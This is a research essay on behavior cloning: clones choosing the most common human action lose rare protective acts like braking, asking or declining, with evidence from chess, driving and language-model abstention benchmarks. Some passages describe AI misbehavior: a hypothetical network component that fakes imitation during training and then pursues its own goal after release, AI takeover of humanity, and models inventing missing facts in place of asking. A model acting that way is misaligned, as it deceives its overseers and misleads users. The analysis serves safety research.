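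To test this, they trained three networks on text records of games from Lichess, an online chess site. The first learned only from players rated up to 1000, the second up to 1300, and the third up to 1500. At a temperature of 0.001, the first two both played at around 1500, well above anyone in their data. (A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76%.) The third did not surpass its limit of 1500.

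The gain came mostly from a small number of positions. In 100 games by the first network, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves matching a strong chess engine's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. The estimated chance of winning rose by only 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than five points in some positions.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues attribute the third network's failure to a lack of variety in its data. In positions that came up often, players' moves varied less as the rating limit rose. The researchers suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes extra random mistakes, but that this relationship doesn't hold between 1500-rated and 2000-rated players.

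Three networks are not enough to establish this. Moves can also vary because several are equally good. The networks received only the list of moves, not the board, so 1500 may be near the limit for this design whatever data it is trained on. A low temperature also suppresses errors that the network itself introduced, so some of the gain may not come from canceling human mistakes.

### How strongly Maia plays

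In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) trained Maia, a set of nine networks, to predict human chess moves. Each network learned from 12 million Lichess games by players at one rating level, from 1100 to 1900. Maia does not look ahead, and it plays the move it predicts is most likely. At their best, the networks matched 51% to 53% of people's moves. Maia 1100 and Maia 1900 matched each other more often, on 65% of moves, which suggests that taking the top prediction removes much of the individuality in human play.

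Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues, in *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, report that each version of Maia plays above the level of the players it learned from. They compare Maia 1100 to a committee of 1100-rated players whose individual mistakes average out.

Lichess ratings support this for the weaker versions of Maia, which were rated higher than the players they copied. Maia 1100 had a blitz rating of 1459 on its Lichess profile, and a rating of 1510 in slower rapid games on an earlier copy of the profile. Maia 1500 had a smaller gain, with a rapid rating of 1662. But Maia 1900 had a blitz rating of 1611, almost 300 points below the players it copied.

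A study with human opponents found a different result for the strongest version. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) introduced Allie, a clone that can imitate players of any chosen rating. Several versions of Allie, along with Maia, played 7,483 blitz games against 2,412 people. For each opponent, the researchers used the Maia network closest to that person's rating. The table gives each program's playing strength.

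| Program | Against 1100-rated players | Against 2500-rated players |
|---|---|---|
| Maia, most probable move | 1251 | 2138 |
| Allie, sampling at the opponent's level | 1134 | 2136 |
| Allie, most probable move at a 2500 level | 1799 | 2260 |
| Allie, at the opponent's level with search | 1196 | 2528 |

Against the strongest players, Maia 1900 had a performance rating of 2138, well above the level of the players it was trained on. Its low Lichess rating may be partly due to opponents learning to beat a program that tends to repeat its replies.

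The figure of 1799 is weak evidence about error canceling, because that version was imitating 2500-rated players. The right-hand column is a fairer comparison, because there both versions of Allie without search were imitating players of about the same level. Taking the most probable move added 124 points but still left Allie about 240 points below the players it imitated.

Strong players think several moves ahead, but the recordings contain only the moves they chose. Without search, Allie made blunders that such players do not. Choosing the most common move can't correct a mistake caused by the clone's own lack of skill. Allie closed the gap with strong players when it was given a search through possible future moves, with more search where a person would think longer.

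Making a clone stronger can make it less like any particular person. *Amadeus* (2026), which models individual chess players, adjusts the probabilities of the top five moves to reach a human-comparable strength. This reduced but did not erase the differences between the modeled players. But in *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026) found that adding a short search to clones of 16 world champions brought the clones' style closer to the champions', even though the clones matched fewer individual moves. Methods that average away individual habits are risky for copying one unusually careful person, because the care may be one of those habits.

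### Which mistakes a vote removes

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang et al., 2025) tested error canceling with simulated experts who wrote about invented facts. Each of 100 experts knew a random 20% of the facts and was wrong about the rest. A language model trained on their writing answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it gave its most probable answer, but only about 20% when it sampled. On a typical fact, about 20 experts gave the right answer, while the other 80 gave many different wrong ones. The right answer therefore only has to be more common than any single wrong answer, even if most experts are wrong.

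Abreu and colleagues point out that real people often share misconceptions, so they also simulated experts who wrote more about the subjects they knew. With enough such experts, the model became almost perfectly accurate even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts. But the experts again seem to have made separate random mistakes, so this is weak evidence about shared misconceptions. Driving data also lacks the advantage of experts contributing more. People who know little about law can stay out of legal discussions, but every driver who passes a stop sign adds to the recordings, however carelessly they drive.

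The most common action is a good choice when three conditions hold. First, people's errors are independent, so they don't concentrate on one wrong action. Second, the model can observe whatever determines the right action. Third, the most common action is right in that particular situation, not just in most situations that look like it. Independent errors alone don't guarantee the third condition. If only 10% of people find the right move and the rest split evenly over three wrong ones, each wrong move is three times as common as the right one.

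An ordinary driving frame usually meets all three conditions. On a clear road, one driver drifts slightly left, another slightly right, and a third taps the brake for no reason. The camera shows the lane, and the right action is to continue. In the earlier log of 1,000 frames, 940 showed no obstacle, and the driver braked in six of those. If those six were mistakes, a clone that always continues in those 940 frames drives better there than the person it copied.

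The 60 frames with an obstacle are different because they combine different situations. The driver continued in 36 of them, but this isn't evidence against braking, because the car was usually still far enough away. A clone that can't observe the distance treats all 60 frames as the same situation.

A chess blunder usually meets the second condition, because the board shows nearly everything that matters. But people often make the same blunder. CSSLab (2020), the research group behind Maia, reports that Maia predicted the exact move more than 25% of the time even when the player made a mistake as bad as giving away a queen. Maia plays the move it predicts, so it would have made those blunders too. Anderson and colleagues describe a tempting but wrong pawn move that the Maia networks predict people will keep playing until they reach a rating of about 1500, so a committee of 1100-rated players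 would always vote for it.

Other mistakes vary from player to player. *Maia-2* (2024), which replaced the original Maia's nine networks with one, found that bad moves are generally harder to predict than good ones because they are more random. But its advantage over the original was larger for errors and blunders than for the best moves, so some mistakes that had looked random were predictable. The largest Maia-3 model, introduced in *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026), matched 57.1% of human moves on a test where the original Maia matched 51.6%. A model that predicts human moves more accurately does not always play better, because it can also reproduce the blunders that many players share.

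A doctor's decision to order a further test may meet none of the three conditions. Suppose 100 patients have identical records, and doctors order a scan for eight of them because those eight looked more ill than their records suggest. If all 100 decisions were right, there are no errors to cancel out, but a clone that takes the most common action would never order the scan, even for patients like those eight.

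Suppose instead that the records given to the model contain everything relevant and all 100 patients need the scan, but only eight of the doctors think of the disease it would detect. The other 92 may have learned from the same textbooks and work under the same time pressure, so their errors are not independent. The most common decision is then wrong for every patient.

### Conventional behavior as a default

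The case for the most common action also supports a broader view that an AI in doubt should do what people usually do. If a common action often led to immediate disaster, people would probably have noticed and stopped doing it. People also expect conventional behavior and plan around it, so a car that drives like the others is easier to avoid than one that takes an unusual path. And a system that keeps to common actions is less likely to carry out a strange and harmful plan, although ordinary actions can still add up to one.

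These are good reasons in familiar situations, but an action's track record covers only the situations where people have used it. The usual driving speed has a good safety record partly because drivers slow down where it would be dangerous. A clone that falls back on the usual speed on an unfamiliar road can't rely on that record.

A habit can also depend on abilities that the clone lacks. A person who rolls through a stop sign may have looked both ways and be ready to brake for a cyclist. A clone that rolls through without looking copies only the risky part of the habit.

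"Conventional" can mean what people do or what they think people should do. Many drivers who roll through stop signs would agree that drivers should stop, and might expect an automated car to stop. But recordings of driving reflect the rule only as far as people followed it.

Using many copies of one system creates a further problem, because identical copies may not disagree the way people do. If each of three doctors independently has an 8% chance of ordering the scan, there is a 22% chance that at least one will. If a clone never orders the scan, consulting three copies of it gives the same result as consulting one.

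Developers could keep much of the benefit by using the most common action for ordinary choices and setting a lower probability threshold for protective actions, based on how much harm would result from missing one. This would not help the 100 patients with identical records. The model gives each of them the same 8% chance of a scan, so any threshold would result in scanning all of them or none.

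## What imitation drops from careful human judgment

In the example of 100 patients with identical records, eight got a scan because a doctor noticed something that wasn't in the record. Much of careful judgment consists of small, rare acts like these, often done for reasons people don't write down.

| What a careful person does | What may prompt it | What a recording often omits |
|---|---|---|
| Notices that a case is unusual | Memory of many ordinary cases | The noticing itself |
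| Slows down | A movement at the edge of the road | Where the driver was looking |
| Checks | A similar case that went wrong last year | The earlier case |
| Asks | A missing fact | Which facts the person already had |
| Declines | A suspicion about the request | Past dealings with whoever made it |
| Hands over to someone else | Tiredness or lack of skill | How tired or skilled the person was |
| Reverses a decision | A phone call or second thoughts | The call or the thoughts |

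A clone can lose any of these by collapsing onto the most frequent human action. Even if it asks as often as people did, it can still ask far too rarely.

### Asking as often as someone who knew more

Leo Gao argues in *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated* (2021) that a cloned model asks for information at a rate that suits the gaps in the demonstrator's knowledge, regardless of the gaps in its own. Cloning rewards the model for doing what the demonstrator did, as often as the demonstrator did it. People ask when they lack a fact and usually don't when they have it, so how often they ask depends on how much they know. The model learns to copy that rate, even though it usually has different information.

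*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) describes a dog owner who asks how much of a drug to give, stating the prescribed dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight. Suppose a vet answers many such messages, has the weight on file for 90% of the dogs, and asks for it for the other 10%. A clone learns from the messages and replies but never receives the files. Suppose also that the dogs weigh 5, 10, 20 or 40 kg, each equally often.

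| Who replies | Right dose | Wrong dose | Asks for the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vet | 90% | 0% | 10% |
| A perfect clone that samples | 22.5% | 67.5% | 10% |
| The same clone, most probable reply | 25% | 75% | 0% |
| A careful person without the files | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The clone in the second row has not collapsed. It asks and gives each dose as often as the vet does, yet two thirds of its replies are wrong. If it always takes the most probable reply, it also collapses. It then never asks, because each dose has a probability of 22.5% and the question only 10%.

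The clone's probabilities are the vet's behavior averaged over the possible weights, as in the earlier formula for missing information. Sampling from that average gives the same results as picking a weight at random and then replying as the vet would for a dog of that weight. Gao's central point is that the clone in effect guesses the missing fact and then acts as confidently as someone who had looked it up. The reply doesn't reveal this failure, because it looks just like one from a vet with the file open.

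The same thing can happen when the person and the model have identical information but different abilities. Gao's example is a calculator that costs a little to use. A model that is worse at mental arithmetic than the people it copied will use the calculator too rarely, and one that is better will use it too often. A clone that has more information than its demonstrators will also ask unnecessary questions and then ignore the answers. Gao considers this less dangerous, although it could lead people to underestimate the model.

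The mathematics is sound, but the amount of harm depends on who provided the demonstrations. Vets who answer strangers online don't have the files either, so a clone of those vets would learn to ask questions. A model trained on both groups might ask at the right times if it could tell from a message which kind of vet would be answering. Gao also attributes false statements by GPT-2 and GPT-3 to this mechanism. This is plausible because people often look things up before they write, but a model can also make false statements because it learned something badly.

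### Treating a guess as evidence

A clone may treat its own guess as knowledge, which makes a wrong guess more damaging. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) explains why, using an example of two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box has the prize and always opens it, so in the recordings the opened box always contains the prize. A model that imitates the expert without this knowledge picks a box at random, then predicts with certainty that the prize is inside, although the chance is only 50%.

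Their second example has five slot machines. The best one pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which is best and plays it 60% of the time, and plays each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose the model tries machine 3 and wins nothing. A loss is only a third as likely on the best machine as on any other, so the probability that machine 3 is the best should fall from 20% to about 8%. But if the model treats its own choice as though the expert had made it, that choice is six times as likely if machine 3 is the best. The two factors multiply to

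$$6\times\tfrac13=2,$$

so losing on machine 3 doubles the odds that it is the best, and the probability rises to 33%.

Ortega and colleagues show three simulated runs of 20 rounds for a model that makes this mistake, and in two of them it settled on the wrong machine. In one of those two, it played machine 3 in 19 of the 20 rounds and won only five rounds in total. When the model learned only from the payouts, all three runs ended on the best machine. Three runs prove little, but the calculation shows why a clone can keep repeating an action that fails.

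The vet's clone has the same problem. In the recordings, every reply that states a dose comes from a vet who had the weight. So once the clone has written a dose, its own text implies that the writer knew the weight, and the clone becomes even less likely to ask a follow-up question. This may be one reason language models correct errors in their own text less often than the same errors in a user's message.

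Ortega and colleagues propose a remedy that resembles DAgger. An expert who knows the hidden fact labels the situations the model reaches through its own choices, and the model learns not to treat those choices as evidence about the fact. They argue that when hidden facts matter, more recordings and a larger network can't replace this feedback. Recordings alone are generally not enough unless developers add assumptions about what the demonstrators knew.

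Ortega and colleagues show that even the corrected model follows Thompson sampling. It draws one possible answer at random, in proportion to its probability, acts as though that answer were true, and learns from the result. This works well for slot machines, where a bad guess wastes one round, but poorly for choosing a drug dose, because the result may come too late to help the dog.

### More context and reinforcement learning

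One fix is to give the model everything the demonstrator knew. If the clone can read the vet's files, it no longer has to guess the weight. Ortega and colleagues agree that the problem becomes small when observations reveal most of what was hidden. Gao accepts the fix in theory but thinks it is impractical for most real work, where people rely on a lot that nobody states. If developers forget to include something, the clone guesses and gives no warning.

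Reinforcement learning is a stronger objection, because it can reward a model for acting on what it actually knows. Gao agrees that an agent earns less if it is too confident or not confident enough. The difficulty is getting the reward right. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses $c$ points, and asking a question ends the attempt with no points. A guess with probability $p$ of being right is worth

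$$p-(1-p)c.$$

With four equally likely weights, $p$ is 25%, so guessing is better than asking when $c$ is below 1/3. If there is no penalty for wrong answers, the model should always guess.

Training can also directly reward clarifying questions. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) reports that language models often commit to one reading of an ambiguous request. Prompting them to ask was not enough, because they then either asked about every request or asked vague questions. The researchers therefore trained a model with two rewards. One measures how much the user's reply raises the probability of the right answer under a separate, fixed model, so a useless question earns little reward. The other rewards or penalizes the model depending on whether it asked about a request that was ambiguous. Their 7-billion-parameter model beat the strongest earlier method on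 three question-answering benchmarks.

This supports Gao's view that reinforcement learning can correct how often a model asks questions. But the second reward needs labels for which requests are ambiguous, so someone must already have noticed the ambiguity. The user also has to be able to answer the question, and *Asking What Matters* (2026) takes this into account when it trains models to ask about software tasks.

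Gao mainly worries that a model will exploit flaws in whatever reward it receives. The usual safeguard is a KL penalty for moving away from the cloned policy, but it penalizes learning to ask as much as learning a harmful trick. Gao suggests looking for a penalty that is small for corrections to confidence and large for other changes.

### How often language models hold back

Most language models in use are trained by imitation and then trained further, so imitation may not be the reason a model rarely asks questions. Kirichenko and colleagues provide some of the best evidence on this because they also tested copies of one model saved after each stage of its training.

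The benchmark contains more than 35,000 questions from 20 datasets. The questions have no definite answer, for example because a fact is missing or the question assumes something false. A model counts as abstaining if it says it doesn't know, points out the problem or asks for more information. Another language model judged the replies, and its judgments matched human labels on 88% of a sample.

The tested models, from 2024 and early 2025, almost always abstained on one set of questions with unknown answers but almost never on a set of medical questions. Scaling Llama models from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters had almost no effect on average. Gao's argument predicts this result if a larger model still lacks what the demonstrators knew, though other explanations also fit.

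In the saved copies, which came from the Tulu 3 family, supervised fine-tuning and preference training made abstention more common for most kinds of question, so imitation does not always suppress it. The exception was questions whose context lacks a necessary detail, like the dog's weight, where abstention fell sharply during supervised fine-tuning. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the training data contained few such questions. If so, the model was imitating people and models who nearly always had enough information to answer.

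Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers then made abstention less common. Here the reward is a likely cause, since it favors definite answers.

Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. When a question lacked a necessary detail, they often invented it, even in mathematics, where their accuracy on answerable questions had improved. Both models learned to reason through supervised fine-tuning on solutions written by other models, rather than through reinforcement learning, so they may have learned from those solutions to always reach an answer.

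Lack of knowledge can't explain all of these failures, because the models had at least some of the ability needed to abstain and did not use it. Their written reasoning often included doubts that were missing from the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly finds that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but fail to abstain. In Kirichenko and colleagues' tests, a system prompt that described when to abstain also helped, without causing many more needless abstentions.

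Asking for clarification matters more for agents, which carry out tasks as well as answering questions. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) points out that an agent that acts too early may make irreversible mistakes. *AM-Bench* (2026) removes or blurs parts of a task and estimates how much an agent would gain from the information it asks for. When the goal was unclear, clarification raised the estimated success rate by an average of 15.3 percentage points. It did less to stop agents from breaking the task's constraints.

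How often agents asked questions also varied widely with the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, so training is only part of the explanation. *LHAW* (2026) tests another influence by varying how burdensome the agent is led to believe a question will be.

Asking questions is easier to study than stopping or handing over a task, because a researcher can delete a fact from the task and count the questions. It is harder to say when a careful person would have stopped or handed the task to someone else. An agent that asks questions when it should may still continue a task that it should stop.

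### The typical driver and the careful driver

In driving, we can compare what most people do with an official standard of care. Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles that aim to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers." *Automated vehicles* (2026), the UK Department for Transport consultation containing the draft principles, describes this standard as higher than that of the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or capable of driving well but not always careful. The consultation was due to close on September 9, 2026, and BIBA (2026), the trade body for British insurance brokers, expected the final statement of principles to go to Parliament in 2027.

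What drivers usually do at stop signs can be far from what careful judgment would recommend. Barnwal, Sharma and colleagues (2022) put cameras in the cars of 32 drivers around Omaha, Nebraska, for four weeks for their study *Glucose Control, Sleep, Obesity, and Real-World Driver Safety at Stop Intersections*. NBC Connecticut filmed more than 2,300 vehicles at five intersections for *Reckless on our Roads*.

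| Recordings | Full stop | Rolling stop | No stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omaha, when other traffic did not affect the driver | 21% | 62% | 17% |
| Connecticut | 24% | 71% | 5.5% |

The Omaha study counted only stops of at least two seconds as full stops, and 18 of its drivers had type 1 diabetes, so its exact figures may not apply elsewhere. But in both places, a clone that took the most common action would roll through without fully stopping.

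A much lower figure comes from Tesla. Notebookcheck's *Elon Musk takes FSD Beta V12 on 45-minute rush hour demo* reports that Musk said in a 2023 video that about 5% of drivers stop completely, and that a colleague corrected this to 0.5% who do so at all stop signs. This is weak evidence because it is a secondhand report of a spoken remark. The 0.5% figure doesn't necessarily conflict with the Omaha figure, since someone who stops fully 21% of the time, independently at each sign, would do so at three signs in a row less than 1% of the time.

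Across all 3,004 usable recordings from the Omaha study, drivers came to a full stop 60% of the time when a crossing vehicle was present and 20% of the time when none was. A clone with good cameras could learn this difference. But a careful driver also stops when the road looks empty, in case there is a cyclist they haven't seen.

Tesla deliberately programmed the rolling stops that led to its 2022 recall, so they are not a case of a clone copying a bad habit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), the feature let cars pass through all-way stops at up to 5.6 miles per hour when seven conditions held. These included good visibility, no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby, and a speed limit of 30 miles per hour or less on every road entering the intersection. The recall covered 53,822 vehicles, and Tesla knew of no crashes caused by the feature.

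Because the behavior was a written rule, anyone with the list of conditions could examine it, and Tesla could switch the feature off with a software update. A cloned habit depends on whatever conditions the network picked up from the recordings, with no list to examine, and removing it means changing the training or adding a rule on top.

The careful action also had a drawback. Some of the Tesla users interviewed for *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023) found the full stops unnatural, and one said they were using the system less as a result.

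Developers can choose to copy better driving than the typical driver's. Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, which Greenspun (2023) quotes, describes how Tesla later trained a neural network on human driving to plan the car's path. Staff graded videos of the driving, and the network learned only from those in which the driver had handled the situation well. Musk told the graders to look for what "a five-star Uber driver would do." The British draft says that data from human drivers should represent drivers who are unimpaired and undistracted and who follow traffic rules.

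Selection can make full stops the most common action in the data, which would fix the stop-sign problem even for a clone that always takes the most common action. It helps less when the data doesn't include the reason for an action. A grader can see that a driver slowed down smoothly, but may not know what the driver had noticed. A passenger may also give five stars to a comfortable ride in which the driver never checked for cyclists.

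Gao's argument applies even to recordings of perfect drivers. In fog, a careful person slows down according to how well people can see. If a car's cameras detect less than a person can see, a clone that copies the person's speed drives too fast for its cameras. The British draft requires a vehicle to recognize its own limits and have a plan for when it may exceed them. Human drivers can demonstrate how they respond to their own limits, which differ from the car's.

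### Testing for a rare action

Suppose a tester gives a clone $n$ independent opportunities to take a protective action, and it never does. If its true probability of acting is $p$ each time, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% gives

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n},$$

because $-\ln 0.05$ is about 3. The tester can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about $3/n$, but can't conclude that it is zero.

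If people ask a question in 10% of cases, 30 cases without a question are enough to show that a clone asks less often. If people take an action in only one case in 1,000, showing that a clone takes it less often requires about 3,000 cases without the action. By the same rule, a car that brakes correctly for 300 pedestrians in a row could still miss one in 100.

The opportunities also have to be independent. Sixty video frames with an obstacle may come from only five encounters, and the exact formula then gives an upper bound as high as 45% for the rate of braking. Three hundred rewordings of one question about a dog are closer to one opportunity than to 300.

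Ordinary use provides few situations that require protective action. The British consultation says early trials are likely to be too small to show whether vehicles meet a numerical safety target, which is one reason it proposes assessing behavior instead. Testers can create more of these situations in simulation or by deleting facts from tasks. They also need to include cases where no protective action is necessary, since a model that asks about everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

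With some models, testers can read the probability of an action directly instead of waiting for it to occur. This works well when the action is a single choice, such as braking. It is harder when the action is asking a question, because a question can be worded in thousands of ways and the tester would have to add up the probabilities of all of them. Neither method covers situations that nobody thought to test. For example, the vet's clone would pass any test in which the owner always stated the dog's weight.

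## Safety plans that rely on imitating careful people

Imitation has appealed to safety researchers partly because it seems to offer some protection in situations that testers don't think to check. A system that imitates a careful person should rarely do anything that person would never do.

Paul Christiano's Arbital essay *Against mimicry* discusses the simplest version of this approach, a "copycat" that predicts what its user would do in its situation and then does it. The copycat won't carry out an elaborate plan to take over the world unless its user would. Christiano considers this safeguard exceptionally simple and easy to understand.

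Cohen and Hutter make a similar argument about human extinction in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. Nobody has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would accept its extinction if they had that control. A clone that took control and let humanity die out would therefore be a very poor imitation of anyone, and an advanced imitation learner should imitate people well.

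Cohen and Hutter answer six objections, most of which involve something inside the clone pursuing a goal of its own. In one, part of the network imitates people during training only so that training will leave it unchanged, then acts on its own goal after release. They reply that this part's only useful job during training would be to pass on the output of whatever part does the imitating. A constant signal could do the same job, so training would tend to replace the scheming part. They admit that this argument isn't conclusive.

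Another objection, from Krueger, is that a clone might learn to pursue a task optimally because that is a simpler rule than pursuing it as a person would. Cohen and Hutter reply that an advanced learner has to explain all its data and will probably make any small change that improves the fit. Frequent-action collapse gives some reason to doubt that it will, because cloned drivers and game players kept simple rules that fit most of their data even though better rules existed.

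Collapse otherwise does little to weaken the argument, since failing to brake does not bring a clone closer to controlling humanity. But a clone can avoid everything the demonstrator would never do and still not be careful, because it can fail to stop, ask or refuse when the demonstrator would have.

### One action in a thousand

Suppose a person takes some protective action in one step in 1,000, and a clone takes it in one step in 10,000. The clone's average loss is above the minimum by

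$$0.001\ln\frac{0.001}{0.0001}+0.999\ln\frac{0.999}{0.9999}\approx 0.0014$$

nats per step. That is about 1% of the 0.135 nats per frame lost by a policy that always predicts a 3% chance of braking in the earlier driving log. Yet if the steps are independent, the chance of at least one protective action in 1,000 steps falls from $1-0.999^{1000}$, or 63%, to $1-0.9999^{1000}$, or 9.5%.

Cohen and Hutter describe the goal of imitation as being indistinguishable from a person. Suppose a judge receives a 1,000-step run, equally likely to come from the person or the clone, and guesses "clone" whenever the protective action is missing. The judge would be right 77% of the time, but only 51% of the time with a 20-step run. This test works only if the judge knows which action to look for.

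Imitation training averages the KL divergence over the person's actions, but guaranteeing that the clone won't cause new kinds of harm requires averaging it over the clone's actions. This table gives the divergence in nats per step.

| Change in the clone | Averaged over the person's actions | Averaged over the clone's actions |
|---|---|---|
| Protective action falls from 1 in 1,000 steps to 1 in 10,000 | 0.0014 | 0.0007 |
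| Protective action falls from 1 in 1,000 steps to zero | Infinite | 0.0010 |
| Harmful action that the person never takes appears in 1 in 1,000 steps | 0.0010 | Infinite |

A limit on the right-hand measure rules out new harmful actions but allows a protective one to disappear. A limit on the left-hand measure still allows new harmful actions, which weakens the case that imitation is safe. If a clone had a one-in-a-million chance of taking a catastrophic action at each step, its average loss would rise by only a millionth of a nat, but it would have a 63% chance of taking that action within a million steps. A low imitation loss is therefore not enough to show that a clone will avoid every action its demonstrator would never take.

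### Mimicry and amplification

Christiano first answers some objections to the copycat that he considers less serious. One is that the user may have information the AI lacks. He replies that the AI can predict what the user would do given only the AI's own sensor readings. This doesn't solve the problem, because even a perfect copycat would still lack the user's information. It would act like the clone trained without the car horn, which braked equally often whether or not a horn had sounded.

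His main objection is that the imitator may lack the person's abilities. Suppose a person stacks blocks in about three seconds in 95% of attempts and knocks the pile over in the other 5%. A robot needs ten seconds to stack them but can knock them over just as the person does. The person never stacks that slowly, so the robot matches the person most often by knocking the pile over every time. Doing so also gives the lowest KL divergence averaged over the robot's actions, $-\ln 0.05$, or 3.0 nats. Any chance of stacking slowly would make the divergence infinite.

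In this example a rare action replaces a common one, which is the reverse of frequent-action collapse. But a difference in ability between the human and the clone could also remove a protective action. Suppose a nurse phones a colleague in 5% of cases and otherwise proceeds, and a clone of the nurse can send messages but can't make calls. A message would be a good substitute for a call, but the nurse never sends one, so the clone matches the nurse most often by always proceeding.

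Christiano concludes that mimicry can't guarantee that an agent will do only what its user would do. He also concludes that such a guarantee isn't desirable, because the robot should stack the blocks slowly even though its user wouldn't. He thinks it is sensible to fall back on maximizing an objective, such as a rater's score for how well the actions reproduce the intended behavior, but he would still like to fix direct imitation.

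Christiano's essay also suggests imitating a person who has help from an AI, so that the demonstrations can go beyond what the person could do alone. For example, one AI might control a robot's basic motions while a second learns to combine them by imitating a person who uses the first. Amplification repeats this process. A person answers a hard question by giving parts of it to copies of the current model, a new model learns to imitate the person and copies working together, and the next round uses the new model.

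Repeated rounds of imitation can make collapse worse. If each new model takes a protective action 80% as often as the group it imitates, and nothing restores the action, then after ten rounds the action occurs at $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%, of its original rate. The person in each round can restore some of the lost protective actions, but only in the parts of the work they handle.

Amplification can also make a rare action routine. Few people stop in the middle of a task to list what could go wrong, but the person in charge can ask one of the copies to do so every time, and the most common response to that request is a list of dangers. This is an advantage over plain imitation as long as the copy has enough context to recognize the dangers. If the person splits the task into very small pieces, perhaps none of the copies will have enough context.

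### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's quantilizers (2016) combine imitation with a limited search for better results. They are an alternative to systems that maximize a stated goal, which can cause harm if the goal leaves something out. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor worked, gives an example in its announcement *New paper* (2015) of an AI that tries to make money on the stock market with no regard for whether it causes a crash.

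A quantilizer starts from a base distribution $\gamma$, such as how often people take each action. It ranks the actions by the stated goal and picks at random from the top share $q$, in proportion to $\gamma$. With $q=0.1$, it picks from the best tenth of what people do. This divides the probability of each action in that tenth by $q$ and reduces the others to zero, so for every action

$$\pi_q(a)\le\frac{\gamma(a)}{q}.$$

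Now let $c(a)\ge 0$ be the harm that the stated goal leaves out. Multiplying both sides by $c(a)$ and adding up over all actions gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_q}[c]\le\frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\gamma}[c].$$

With $q=0.1$, the expected harm is at most ten times what people cause. *When to use quantilization* describes the original setting as one where whatever the goal omits can only make things worse. It also explains that human behavior is a useful starting point because people may forget some possible failures when they write down a goal, but are less likely to leave out mistakes they often make themselves.

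The first inequality limits how common an action can become, but not how rare. Suppose 5% of people check a ladder before climbing it, and the stated goal is to finish quickly. Checking takes time, so a quantilizer that picks from the fastest tenth of human attempts never checks the ladder.

The harm from climbing a faulty ladder still counts toward $c$. If people check at random, many of them climb faulty ladders too, and the bound holds. But suppose one ladder in 20 is faulty, and people check exactly when they feel a wobble that the quantilizer can't detect. Then people never get hurt, so the right-hand side of the second inequality is zero, yet the quantilizer climbs every faulty ladder. The bound fails because it assumes that an action is equally harmful whoever chooses it, which is false when people act on information the quantilizer lacks.

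A quantilizer's base distribution can also be a clone instead of the people it imitates. The bound is then relative to the clone, and if the clone never takes a protective action, neither will the quantilizer. If the clone still takes the action at one step in 10,000 and the stated goal rewards it, a quantilizer with $q=0.01$ can take it up to 100 times as often. Quantilizers can therefore repair a partial collapse, but only if someone thought to include the protective action in the goal.

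Choosing separately at each step weakens the protection, because the factors of $1/q$ multiply. With $q=0.1$, ten choices in a row could make some sequence of actions $10^{10}$ times as likely. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions and gives a polynomial-time algorithm for finding the policy, which need not be much harder than ordinary optimization.

### Asking when candidate policies disagree

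*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) gives the most direct treatment of when a clone should ask for help. Its learner starts with no demonstrations and is never reset, so it can't start over after a mistake. At any step it can ask the demonstrator to choose the next action.

The learner keeps a large set of candidate policies and gives more weight to those that have predicted the demonstrator's choices well. A setting called $\alpha$ determines how many of them it takes seriously. For each action, it uses the lowest probability that any serious candidate gives:

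$$\pi_{\text{learner}}(a)=\min_{\pi'}\pi'(a).$$

If the candidates disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 1, and the learner asks for help with the probability left over.

Suppose a driver brakes 90% of the time when a pedestrian steps into the road. One serious candidate has learned this, while another has collapsed and brakes only 5% of the time. The learner takes each action with the lowest probability that any serious candidate gives it, which is 5% for braking and 10% for continuing, and asks the driver in the other 85% of cases. One good candidate is therefore enough to prevent most of the collapse, since the car brakes in $0.05+0.85\times0.9$, or about 82%, of cases when the driver's answers are included, compared with 5% under the collapsed candidate alone.

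The method does much worse if nothing the learner observes explains why the driver brakes. From the learner's observations, braking then has a 1-in-1,000 chance in every frame. If one candidate gives that probability and another gives 1 in 10,000, the learner queries the driver in 0.09% of frames. But these queries come at random moments, when the driver usually has no reason to brake, so only one in 1,000 gets the answer "brake". The car still brakes in only about one frame in 10,000.

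The learner asks questions based on its own uncertainty, not on how often the demonstrator asked, which avoids part of the problem that Gao described. But candidates that all lack the same fact may not disagree. In the vet's clone example, they could all give each dose a probability of 22.5%, and the learner would then choose a dose at random without consulting the vet.

Cohen and colleagues prove that the learner queries the demonstrator less and less often, and that an event the demonstrator makes sufficiently unlikely also stays unlikely when the learner acts. Drivers make hitting a pedestrian unlikely by braking, so the theorem can in principle cover the harm from losing a protective action. This is an advantage over a guarantee that covers only harmful actions. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that the learner keeps the protective action itself. Cohen and colleagues note that there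 may be some events "that only the demonstrator would cause."

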